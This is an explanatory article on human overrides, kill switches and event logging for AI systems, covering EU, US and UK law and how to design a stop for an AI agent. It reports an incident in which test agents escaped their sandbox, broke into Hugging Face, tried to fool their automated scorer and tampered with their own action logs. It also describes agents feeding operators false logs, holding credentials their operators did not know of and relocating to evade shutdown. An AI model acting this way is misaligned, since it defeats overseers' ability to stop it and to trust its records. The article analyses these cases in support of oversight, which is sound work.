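# Human override and open data protocols in the design of AI systems

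## What a human override and an open data protocol are, and why AI designs call for them

A human override is a feature that lets a person overrule an automated system's decision, take over its task or stop the system. An open data protocol is a published specification, free for anyone to implement, for how a system formats and exchanges data. It lets software from other suppliers read what the system received and did and, in some designs, send it commands. Both ideas are older than artificial intelligence (AI). Factories have emergency stops, and email works between rival companies because the message format is public. Both matter in AI design because software now makes decisions that people used to make, often with nobody checking each one.

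### Rejection, takeover and stop

Rejection is the mildest override because it sets aside one output and leaves the system running. Many US election offices use software to compare the signature on a mail-in ballot with the one on file, but the software is less accurate for voters who have a disability, a hyphenated name or a changed name. When it flags a valid signature, an election official can look at the envelope and accept it. The White House's non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022, now archived) uses this example and counts at least 24 states whose laws give voters a way to correct a wrongly flagged ballot if the official's review does not settle the matter.

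In a takeover, a person takes control of a task already under way. For example, a caller stuck in an automated telephone menu dials zero, and an operator takes over the call. A takeover is more work for the person than a rejection, because they have to work out what has been done and what remains.

A stop halts the system or part of it. In Hall's September 2026 article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the example of a factory with "one big switch" that shuts off every machine. He said such a switch for AI was more an aspiration than a reality. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, was more optimistic about single sites, where someone can unplug a cable, but thought a worldwide stop almost impossible. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute rejected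 the popular name "kill switch" because AI products are webs of connected technologies. These views are largely compatible, since cutting power to one known server is easy, but stopping a system gets harder as it runs in more places and more systems depend on it.

Stopping an AI system also leaves its work undone, so a person, an older system or a second supplier must be ready to take over as a fallback. For example, when an electronic card reader fails, a building manager can open the door. Colorado required people to have a smartphone to claim unemployment benefits but had no fallback ready, and the White House reported that many people went without access as a result.

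### Approving every action, or watching and stepping in

Some systems act only after a person approves, an arrangement engineers often call "human in the loop". Others act while a person watches and steps in if something looks wrong, often called "human on the loop". The overseer is the person assigned to watch the system and authorised to override it. If the overseer does nothing, a human-in-the-loop system waits, while a human-on-the-loop system goes ahead.

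Hospitals use human review both before and after an AI system acts. The chief medical information officer at WakeMed in North Carolina told *Becker's Hospital Review* that a person had always stood between the AI and the patient ("How do hospitals define 'safe to deploy' for AI?"). At the health system WellSpan, the AI assistant ANNA handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month without a clinician present, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). That is more than three calls a minute around the clock, too many for anyone to approve each sentence before ANNA speaks it. WellSpan instead limits ANNA to a narrow set of tasks and has a person review every interaction before it gives the system more autonomy. This review comes too late to fix a mistake during the call, but it can prevent the same mistake in later calls.

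A human override matters most for agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, often many in a row without a person's approval. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter on AI in academic medical centers, places the safety boundary between suggesting an action and executing it. When AI only makes a suggestion, the clinician is still the one who acts, but an agent may message a patient or update a medication list before its supervisor has approved any of the steps. According to the chapter, most of these centers designed their rules for AI that only advises.

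### Open data protocols and what an overseer needs from them

A protocol is open if its format is public, even if the data stays secret. Anyone may write a program that sends and reads email, since the specification is public, but that doesn't entitle them to read a stranger's mailbox. A hospital could likewise publish the format of its event log, a time-stamped record of what a system received and did and of the commands people gave it, and still let only its own staff and an auditor read the entries. The White House blueprint similarly combined openness and secrecy. It called for regular public reports on human review, in machine-readable form, and for access to source code and documentation that could remain private under confidentiality rules or court orders.

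Overrides depend on such data at two moments. Before stepping in, an overseer has to know that something is wrong, and with AI this is often hard to tell. A model's accuracy can drift as the patient population changes, and a hospital may learn of it only when patients do worse, as Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI pilot era is over for health systems* warns. Hospitals also cannot rely on patients to report the problem. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from two health-policy and AI-governance groups at Duke University, point out that clinical AI works largely out of patients' sight, so even a patient who reports harm may not mention the tool that contributed to it.

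After an override, someone has to be able to show what happened and whether it worked. The White House wanted operators to report how many people asked for human review, how long they waited and what came of it. It also said that a reviewer's new decision must reach every component of the automated system, and that the operator must undo the effects of the old one. If a benefits office clears a false fraud flag in one database but the claimant's wages are still withheld because the flag remains in another, the override hasn't worked.

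A company can do all this with a private format if it built every component and employs everyone who needs to read the log. An open protocol becomes useful when either condition fails, for instance when a hospital buys tools from a dozen suppliers or an outside investigator has to read the log.

### The arguments for an override

The oldest argument for a human override is that, however rigorously designers test a system, it will meet cases they did not foresee. The White House concluded from this that people need a human fallback. That conclusion also assumes that a person on the spot can recognise at least some of the failures and do better. Often they plainly can. In one case from the White House's blueprint, hospital software confused a woman's medication history with her dog's. Once she had tracked the error down, anyone could see it, but the doctors were afraid to override the system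 and she could not get pain relief. The White House also conceded that human reviewers make mistakes. The argument therefore supports giving people the power to override a system, but not assuming that they will use it or use it correctly.

A separate argument is that people can fairly answer only for what they had the power to change, so an organisation that wants someone to answer for an AI system's decisions must give that person the means to alter them. The blueprint describes a large corporation that automated performance evaluation, after which workers lost their jobs with no human review or appeal. No manager had made the decision, so the workers had nobody to argue with. Joyce and colleagues say clear accountability for each clinical tool is essential but "often lacking in practice". They want hospitals to settle who reviews the monitoring results, who manages new versions and who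 takes the final decision on safety. An organisation may appoint an overseer chiefly to have someone to blame. Under this argument, though, an overseer who lacks the time, information or authority to intervene cannot fairly be held responsible.

If an AI agent takes more actions than people can approve, requiring approval either slows it to a human pace, which removes much of the reason for using it, or becomes a formality. The main control left is then the power to step in. But a person who is too slow to approve the actions may also be too slow to notice when they go wrong, so a stop button would not be enough without automatic monitoring.

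The remaining argument is that a system may pursue a goal nobody intended. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Sometimes a model finds a way to earn the reward that its developers never meant to allow, which is called reward hacking. Such a system may show no sign of malfunction, because it is succeeding by the measure it was trained on. Its developers therefore cannot rely on it to halt itself, and the control has to come from outside. For years the evidence for this worry came mostly from small, harmless cases, but a large one occurred in July 2026.

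### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was testing several models on a set of very hard cybersecurity problems, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now available to the public, and a more capable research prototype. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Agents running on these models left the test environment, which OpenAI had built to keep them off the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

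Even a well-built human override can't help people who don't know they need it. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and July 13, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data. An internal alert followed on July 19, OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on July 20, and on July 21 it publicly took responsibility (OpenAI, 2026). By then, Hugging Face's staff and their AI tools had already stopped the activity on the company's systems. OpenAI was running the agents, but it did not learn of the break-in until about a week after it happened. Its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers in charge of the test, and the company later admitted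 that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

Hugging Face was better placed because it collected security data and monitored it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how automated analysis of that data flagged the intrusion, and how staff then rebuilt the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events. With AI tools, the reconstruction took hours rather than the days the company would normally have expected. Staff ran the analysis on the company's own machines so that none of the attacker's data left the company, and the record was useful without being made public. This is good evidence for keeping an event log and monitoring it automatically, but not for open formats, since Hugging Face was reading its own records.

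The incident is also relevant to the argument from unintended goals, though accounts of the agents' goal have changed. In its July statement, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test and said they had broken in to obtain the answers. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups that examined about 1,300 agent transcripts at OpenAI's request, reached a different view in August. They told Forlini that the agents could already produce an answer to any of the problems, and that they broke in mainly to learn how to trick the automated scorer into accepting those answers. Some 700 agents took part. The effort to deceive the scorer included tampering with the logs of the agents' own actions, which shows the risk of relying on a record that the recorded system can edit.

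On either account, the agents were trying to get a test result by unauthorised means, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". How far this applies to ordinary products is less certain, because the test prompted the models to carry out advanced attacks with reduced safeguards, and some of its problems may have been impossible to solve. A scheduling assistant works under none of those conditions. But the argument assumes only that a system may pursue a goal nobody intended, and one documented case on this scale is enough to show that.

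*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI shut down the prototype, restricted access to it, and halted some of its AI training for two weeks. OpenAI also promised faster ways to detect and stop unsafe test activity. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted the details of the attack released for the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A bill before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. Vermeer doubted that this ability would be enough. He told Hall that a company loses money and ground to its competitors when it shuts a system down, so it has an incentive not to use a switch even when building one is trivial. The two-week pause shows that a company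 will sometimes accept such losses, at least once the damage is public.

### Hospitals that design the stop before launch

Hospitals are adopting the same feature to deal with a more ordinary danger, mostly drift and bias in tools that worked well at launch but may not six months later. *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, September 22, 2026) reports that Hasan Ahmad, a physician at Parkview Health in Indiana, and other heads of health technology now have an AI tool's kill switch designed before the tool goes live. Parkview also sorts its tools by risk and has a steering committee that manages changes to them after launch. Staff who have come to depend on a tool need to know beforehand who may switch it off and how they will work without it.

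Hospitals whose leaders describe them to a trade magazine are probably ahead of the rest, so the practice may be less widespread than the headline suggests. Six months earlier, Joyce and colleagues had found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI. They recommended that hospitals plan how to pause or decommission a tool in an emergency. Because a hospital must know which tools it is running before it can pause one, they also recommended a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool in the organisation, with the name of the person accountable for each.

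## What laws and standards require

Laws required overrides before people worried about AI agents. The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive required manufacturers to fit most machines with an emergency stop that works in every operating mode and halts the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, has given people a right to human intervention in some important decisions made solely by computer, such as the refusal of an online loan.

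### The kill function in algorithmic trading

The nearest precedent for stopping AI agents comes from finance. Trading algorithms, like many AI agents, act too fast for people to approve each action. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires investment firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they use.

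Other duties in the regulation make the kill function usable. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can tell a faulty algorithm's orders from the rest. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. Compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be able at all times to reach someone who does. A companion regulation requires the exchange to be able to cancel a firm's orders when the firm has lost the technical means to do so. High-frequency traders must also keep a record of every order for five years, in a prescribed format.

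The kill function does not undo completed trades, so a firm may be left holding shares it never meant to buy. The function works because orders have a standard form and pass through a limited number of venues. An office agent that sends emails, edits files and makes payments has no single point where someone could cancel everything at once.

### What the EU AI Act gives the overseer

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, extends the duty to a much wider class of software, which it calls high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of their purpose, such as hiring, policing or running critical infrastructure, and others because they are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The provider, the organisation that develops the system and places it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

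Article 14(4) lists what the overseer must be able to do. Suppose a company uses software to rank job applicants and assigns a recruiter to oversee it. The recruiter must be able to understand the software's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it behaves oddly, for instance when everyone with a career break drops to the bottom of the list. The recruiter must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, and to interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 80 is a probability or only a place in the ranking. In any particular case, the recruiter must be able to decide not to use the software, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Finally, the recruiter must be able to intervene in the software's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button "or a similar procedure"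 that halts it in a safe state. A safe state, which need not be "off", is the condition in which a halted system does the least harm.

The provider must enable all of these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 also ties oversight to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. Read literally, the qualifier also applies to the ability to stop the system, so the Act does not require a stop button on every high-risk system. The recruiter may need only the freedom to ignore the ranking and stop using the software, while software that controls pressure in a gas network would almost certainly need a stop button. The provider first decides which measures are needed but must be able to defend that decision, because the technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs.

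The Act has a stricter rule for software that identifies people at a distance by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

Staff can use a stop button only if they have the authority to press it, so Article 26 places part of the duty on the deployer, here the company that is hiring. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in the job. It must also suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions.

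### Logs under the AI Act

The Act is less specific about data. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace dangerous situations and monitor how the systems perform in use. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. A provider must also give the authorities access to its logs if they make a reasoned request.

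The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the match. For other systems, the Act does not expressly require the log to show that an overseer rejected an output or stopped the system, and it prescribes no format, though European logging standards are in preparation. A deployer that wants to know how often its staff override a system should therefore require override logging in the purchase contract. It may also want to keep the logs for longer than six months, since a rejected applicant may not suspect discrimination until a year later.

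Breaching these duties can cost a provider or deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two.

### The new dates and the unfinished standard

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. The recruiter's ranking software falls under the earlier date, and an AI safety component in a medical device falls under the later one.

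The Omnibus also narrows which systems the duties cover. An AI feature that only assists users or improves performance no longer automatically counts as a safety component if its failure would not endanger anyone's health or safety. Machinery is no longer on the list of products whose AI safety components must meet the full high-risk rules, and the EU will need further legislation to set the rules for it. The Omnibus also softens a general duty to train staff, so companies must now take measures to support their employees' knowledge of AI rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. White & Case point out, however, that the delay does not much reduce the work companies will eventually have to do.

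One reason for the delay is that many of the technical standards do not exist yet. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, including one on human oversight. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that does so gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities have to prove that its system breaks the law. The presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the finished standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

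The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, was still a draft on March 11, 2026, when Serbia's standards institute approved a project to adopt it. According to the institute's catalogue entry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the standard will contain terminology, requirements and guidance on transparency and human oversight for organisations in any sector. The Commission expected the first AI Act standards to appear during 2026. Without a finished standard, a provider that wants to know how fast a stop must work has little guidance beyond the general wording of Article 14.

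### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able under Article 93 to require a provider to restrict such a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). It is unknown whether the Commission has used this power, because the AI Office, the Commission department in charge, publishes nothing about its use.

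Article 93 gives a power over the supply of a model, but it does not require a provider to build and test a way to halt the model within minutes. It is also poorly suited to models that a company uses only internally. Incident reporting has the same gap. Providers of models that pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk on the scale of the whole EU market, must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. It is unsettled whether this duty covered the July break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI says it had never placed the model behind the intrusion on the market.

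### The AI Kill Switch Act

No federal law in the United States imposes a general duty to build overrides into AI. A bill before Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would impose such a duty on a small number of very large companies. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on July 23. The text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, so its main provisions predate OpenAI's July 21 acceptance of responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in.

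The bill covers a company only if developing its system took more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices, and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The company must also offer the system to others, for example as a hosted service. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial systems are exempt. Because of the revenue threshold, a start-up with a very capable model but few customers would not be covered at first. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill's passage and every year after that.

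Within the same 90 days the department would have to issue rules on what covered companies must be able to do:

- stop the model from running (in the bill's words, "stop inference");
- end users' access to it;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that threatens a serious incident or breaks the law or the terms of service;
- shut the system down.

The department would also have to consider requiring milder, graduated measures when there is a credible risk but no incident yet, though it would not have to adopt them. A company might slow the model, give it less computing power, switch off one of its capabilities, suspend it, or move the operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The department would also have to consider the danger that such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. Its voluntary standards on how to shut a system down would be due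 180 days after passage, three months after the deadline for the binding rules.

#### When the government could order a stop

The department could give an emergency order only after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The term includes interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also includes a system hiding its actions, intentions or capabilities from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.

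The remaining kind of incident is a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This definition is very broad and has no minimum level of harm, so a customer-service agent that learned to close complaints without resolving them might qualify. The main protection against overuse is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

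A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour) and its telemetry (the data a running system reports about itself). It would also have to notify operators and users as far as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify compliance by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review, and report to Congress. Even without an order, companies would have to report every covered incident to the department within 15 days of learning of it. The bill exempts non-public information in these submissions from freedom-of-information laws, so customers and outside researchers might learn nothing about what went wrong. It prescribes no format for the data.

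An appeal would not delay the stop. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the department did not answer within five days. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review it.

Penalties run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. The higher penalty would be nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company with $500 million in annual revenue, and about 15% of the daily revenue of one with $50 billion. If stopping the model halted most of its sales, the larger company would lose less money by defying the order, at least until a court intervened. The bill lets the department ask the Attorney General to sue.

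#### The July incident and the bill's prospects

The bill might not have applied to the incident that brought it to public attention. It covers only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming (deliberately searching a system for weaknesses) or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as something done in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exception stopped applying when the agents left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and the research prototype was not offered to customers. If Congress wants the law to cover similar incidents, it should specify what counts as structured testing and whether unreleased models are covered.

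In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. The legislation tracker PolicyRisk lists cosponsors from both parties through October 5, including Republican Anna Paulina Luna. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends in January.

### Other American measures

The US government can already use export controls to limit access to a model. In a July press article on his office's website, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu said that the Commerce Department had used them to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, but they are not designed to halt a system that has started to misbehave.

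The other main proposal in the House is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would instead keep state laws where they protect people better than the federal rules, but Broadband Breakfast found that no new bill text had followed. Anyone designing for several states could largely follow one set of federal rules under the original text, but could still face stricter state requirements under the outline.

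OpenAI supports binding federal rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, called for common standards on when AI development should slow or stop, and for a duty to monitor models for misaligned behaviour. Lehane also endorsed four California bills then awaiting the governor's decision. As described in the article, the bills cover independent safety assessors, standards for AI auditors, the protection of young users and the screening of synthetic genes, but not a duty to build a stop mechanism.

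On September 2, OpenAI told two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that it was building automated shutdown for its systems, but it did not give them the logs of the July incident, The Next Web reported. Casar called the refusal deeply concerning. Lieu's bill would let the department subpoena such records if the bill covered both the company and the system.

Several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). The Accord's commitments are voluntary, so it gives no regulator the power to order a stop.

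### Why the UK government refused a stop power

British ministers have rejected a general power to shut off AI systems. Members of both houses of Parliament had proposed adding one to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with protecting essential services. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones called it a "vital safety net" against a runaway system that might damage national infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* sets out a similar clause by a Labour MP, which would let regulations give a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, in a security or operational emergency.

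The Cabinet Office, which leads on AI safety, answered that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes its explanation to the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect the country from superintelligent systems built in the United States. Their argument is a good reply to anyone who expects a national switch to remove a global danger, but it is weaker against Sobel's proposal, which includes systems in data centres that a British minister could order to close. The government's opposition did not end the proposals, but it made them unlikely to become law.

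In August the government nevertheless proposed narrower powers over technology suppliers. Ministers would be able to order companies in sectors such as energy, water, transport and health to restrict, disable or remove a particular supplier's products on national security grounds. Martin (2026) explains in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that an order could remain partly secret because ministers would have to name the company that received it but not the supplier. If the product were an AI system, the customer would have to carry out the order and would need a fallback ready.

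By early September ministers were also exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). On October 12 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government would set up a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later the government tabled a further amendment to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

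Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the new clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and punish those that refuse. If an energy company used a foreign model, the model's developer could fall under the law as a critical supplier. Smith also complains that Parliament would have little time to examine the clause.

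In August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that use AI agents to keep an emergency shutdown capability, so that they can quickly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the agency also recommends logging what agents do and making each action traceable to a particular system or user. The trading rule has a similar requirement, but for AI agents in general these measures are still only advice.

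### The main instruments compared

| Instrument | Who it binds | Override duty | Data duty | Binding? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU algorithmic trading rule (2017/589) | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | Trace each order to its source; high-frequency traders keep records for five years | Yes | Since January 2018 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Enable overseers to reject outputs, intervene and stop the system in a safe state, "as appropriate and proportionate" | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Yes, once it applies | December 2, 2027 (stand-alone); August 2, 2028 (in products) |
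| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Providers of general-purpose models | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model if the Commission requires it | Serious-incident reports for systemic-risk models, under a separate article | Yes | Commission power since August 2, 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Organisations that choose to follow it | Requirements and guidance on human oversight | Requirements and guidance on transparency | No | Draft as of March 2026 |
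| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Companies above the $100 million and $500 million thresholds | Keep the ability to stop, suspend and shut down; obey emergency orders | Report incidents within 15 days; preserve weights and telemetry after an order | Not law | In committee, late November 2026 |
| UK stop-power amendments | AI systems and data centres | Shut down on a minister's order in an emergency | None in the shutdown power itself | Not law; government opposed | Rejected by ministers in September 2026 |
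| UK supplier power | Companies in critical sectors | Restrict, disable or remove a supplier's product when ordered | Ministers publish a notice that need not name the supplier | Proposed | August 2026 |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre guidance | Organisations that use AI agents | Keep an emergency shutdown capability | Log actions and make them traceable | No | August 2026 |

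## Choosing what a human can stop and what state the system is left in

Where the AI Act requires a stop button, the button must leave the system in a safe state, but the designer still has to work out which part should stop and which state is safe. For example, a company might use an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, matches them with purchase orders, updates suppliers' bank details and sends payment instructions to the bank. It runs on a model hosted by an outside provider and connects to the company's accounts software and bank through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programs send each other requests. If the accounts team discovers that the agent has paid an invoice twice, the team's options depend on three choices the designer made earlier: at what level people can intervene, how strong the intervention is, and what state it leaves the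 payments in.

### From one payment to a whole data centre

People can intervene anywhere from the software to the building that houses the computers. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls these places intervention levels. Each level has an "intervention owner", the person or organisation with the technical control to carry out a stop, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. An action can be narrow or broad at any level. For example, a network operator can block one internet address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole site.

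A broader action may disrupt more uninvolved people, so Feldgoise and colleagues suggest looking for the least disruptive action that will halt the incident. Whoever orders the stop also needs to know where the incident comes from, who owns the control, how to reach that owner and how to check that the stop worked. The designer of the invoice agent can write down most of this information before launch.

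A human can stop a single output. For example, a clerk can hold back one payment before it goes to the bank without stopping anything else. This is enough if one invoice is wrong, but if a fault keeps producing duplicates, the clerk has to catch every one.

The company's IT administrator can instead withdraw one tool or permission, such as the power to send payments, while the agent goes on reading invoices and proposing what to pay. This works only if the designer gave the agent separate credentials (the passwords or digital keys that prove its identity) for email, the accounts software and the bank. If one key opens all three, withdrawing it stops everything the agent does. An agent may also accumulate more access than it needs. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* recommends halting such an agent until staff have removed its privileges and properly reauthorised its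 access.

Suspending the agent's account stops all of its tasks and those of any person or program sharing the login. For a financial agent that routes transactions wrongly, TechTarget suggests blocking all API access until staff have restored the last configuration known to work and finished investigating. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product that blocks credentials to halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account. At the widest setting, responding to an invoicing fault would also stop the company's customer-service agent.

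Blocking an account does little to stop an agent that has another one. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, cites signs that agents have acquired and used credentials and accounts unknown to their operators. The invoice company can limit this danger by having its bank accept the agent's instructions from only one named credential.

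The provider controls the model service, and shutting it down takes the model away from every customer. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had this effect in June 2026. The government's directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to ensure compliance. Its other models stayed up. The directive arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and the suspension lasted 19 days, according to McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026). A company whose invoice agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost it with almost no warning, although neither the company nor the agent had done anything wrong. The company would also have been wise to test the agent again before relying on it, because the models came back with new safeguards and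 changes to access.

At the network level, the company can disconnect the agent's server, which also cuts off any other program running there. Isolating a system in somebody else's building is harder. Colgan and colleagues point out that many private parties would have to cooperate, including internet carriers, internet exchanges and firms that rent out data-centre space. They add that a single missed path could defeat the effort, and they consider the legal powers to compel these firms ill-suited, untested or both.

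Cloud providers and data-centre operators can disconnect individual chips, but one chip may be serving many customers. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could be made to stop working unless it received a message from the authorities each minute. Nobody would then have to find the right chip in an emergency, but a network fault might halt thousands of chips doing harmless work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches, limits on the connections between chips, and external measurements that help classify what a data centre is computing. Such controls suit a government that wants to restrict dangerous AI development, but they are far too coarse for correcting a small error such as a duplicate invoice.

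Closing a data centre stops every customer's work there. If the operator refuses, the authorities may need a court order, which takes time. Colgan and colleagues put cutting grid electricity last on a six-step ladder of responses because it is the least precise and the costliest. It may not work, since backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. They also conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully order such a cut at short notice. Cutting the power would not recover the invoice company's money either, because the bank would still carry out instructions it had already received.

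The right level therefore depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues note that blocking an internet address or API access could stop a criminal misusing a commercial model, while stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader actions at once. For the duplicate payment, the accounts team should first have the administrator withdraw the agent's permission to pay. If payments continue, the administrator can suspend the account and then disconnect the server.

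### Copies that the developer cannot reach

Some developers release their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them, which means the model service has no single owner. The developer can take down the download page and close its own hosted version, but copies already downloaded will keep working. Revoking the licence may give the developer grounds to sue, but it does not stop those copies from running.

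A developer can lose this control without releasing the weights to the public. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a closed model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build but gives the developer no operational control over the resulting agent or its hardware. In the scenario, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations. The developer cannot shut it down, and the firm does not know that it should because the agent is feeding it false logs.

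Every copy still needs chips, electricity and, to do much harm at a distance, a network connection and accounts on other people's systems. Whoever controls any of these can stop that copy. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run one are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could train one. Colgan and colleagues also warn that a shutdown is unlikely to work on an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order the shutdown.

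This is a serious problem for a government that wants to recall a dangerous model worldwide, but much less of one for the invoice company. If the company runs a downloaded model on its own server, it holds the model-level control itself, and a provider's outage will not disable the agent. It does not need to stop the other copies, since only its own copy has access to its bank account. But it has no provider that might notice a problem and step in, so it has to do all the monitoring itself.

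### How strong the action should be

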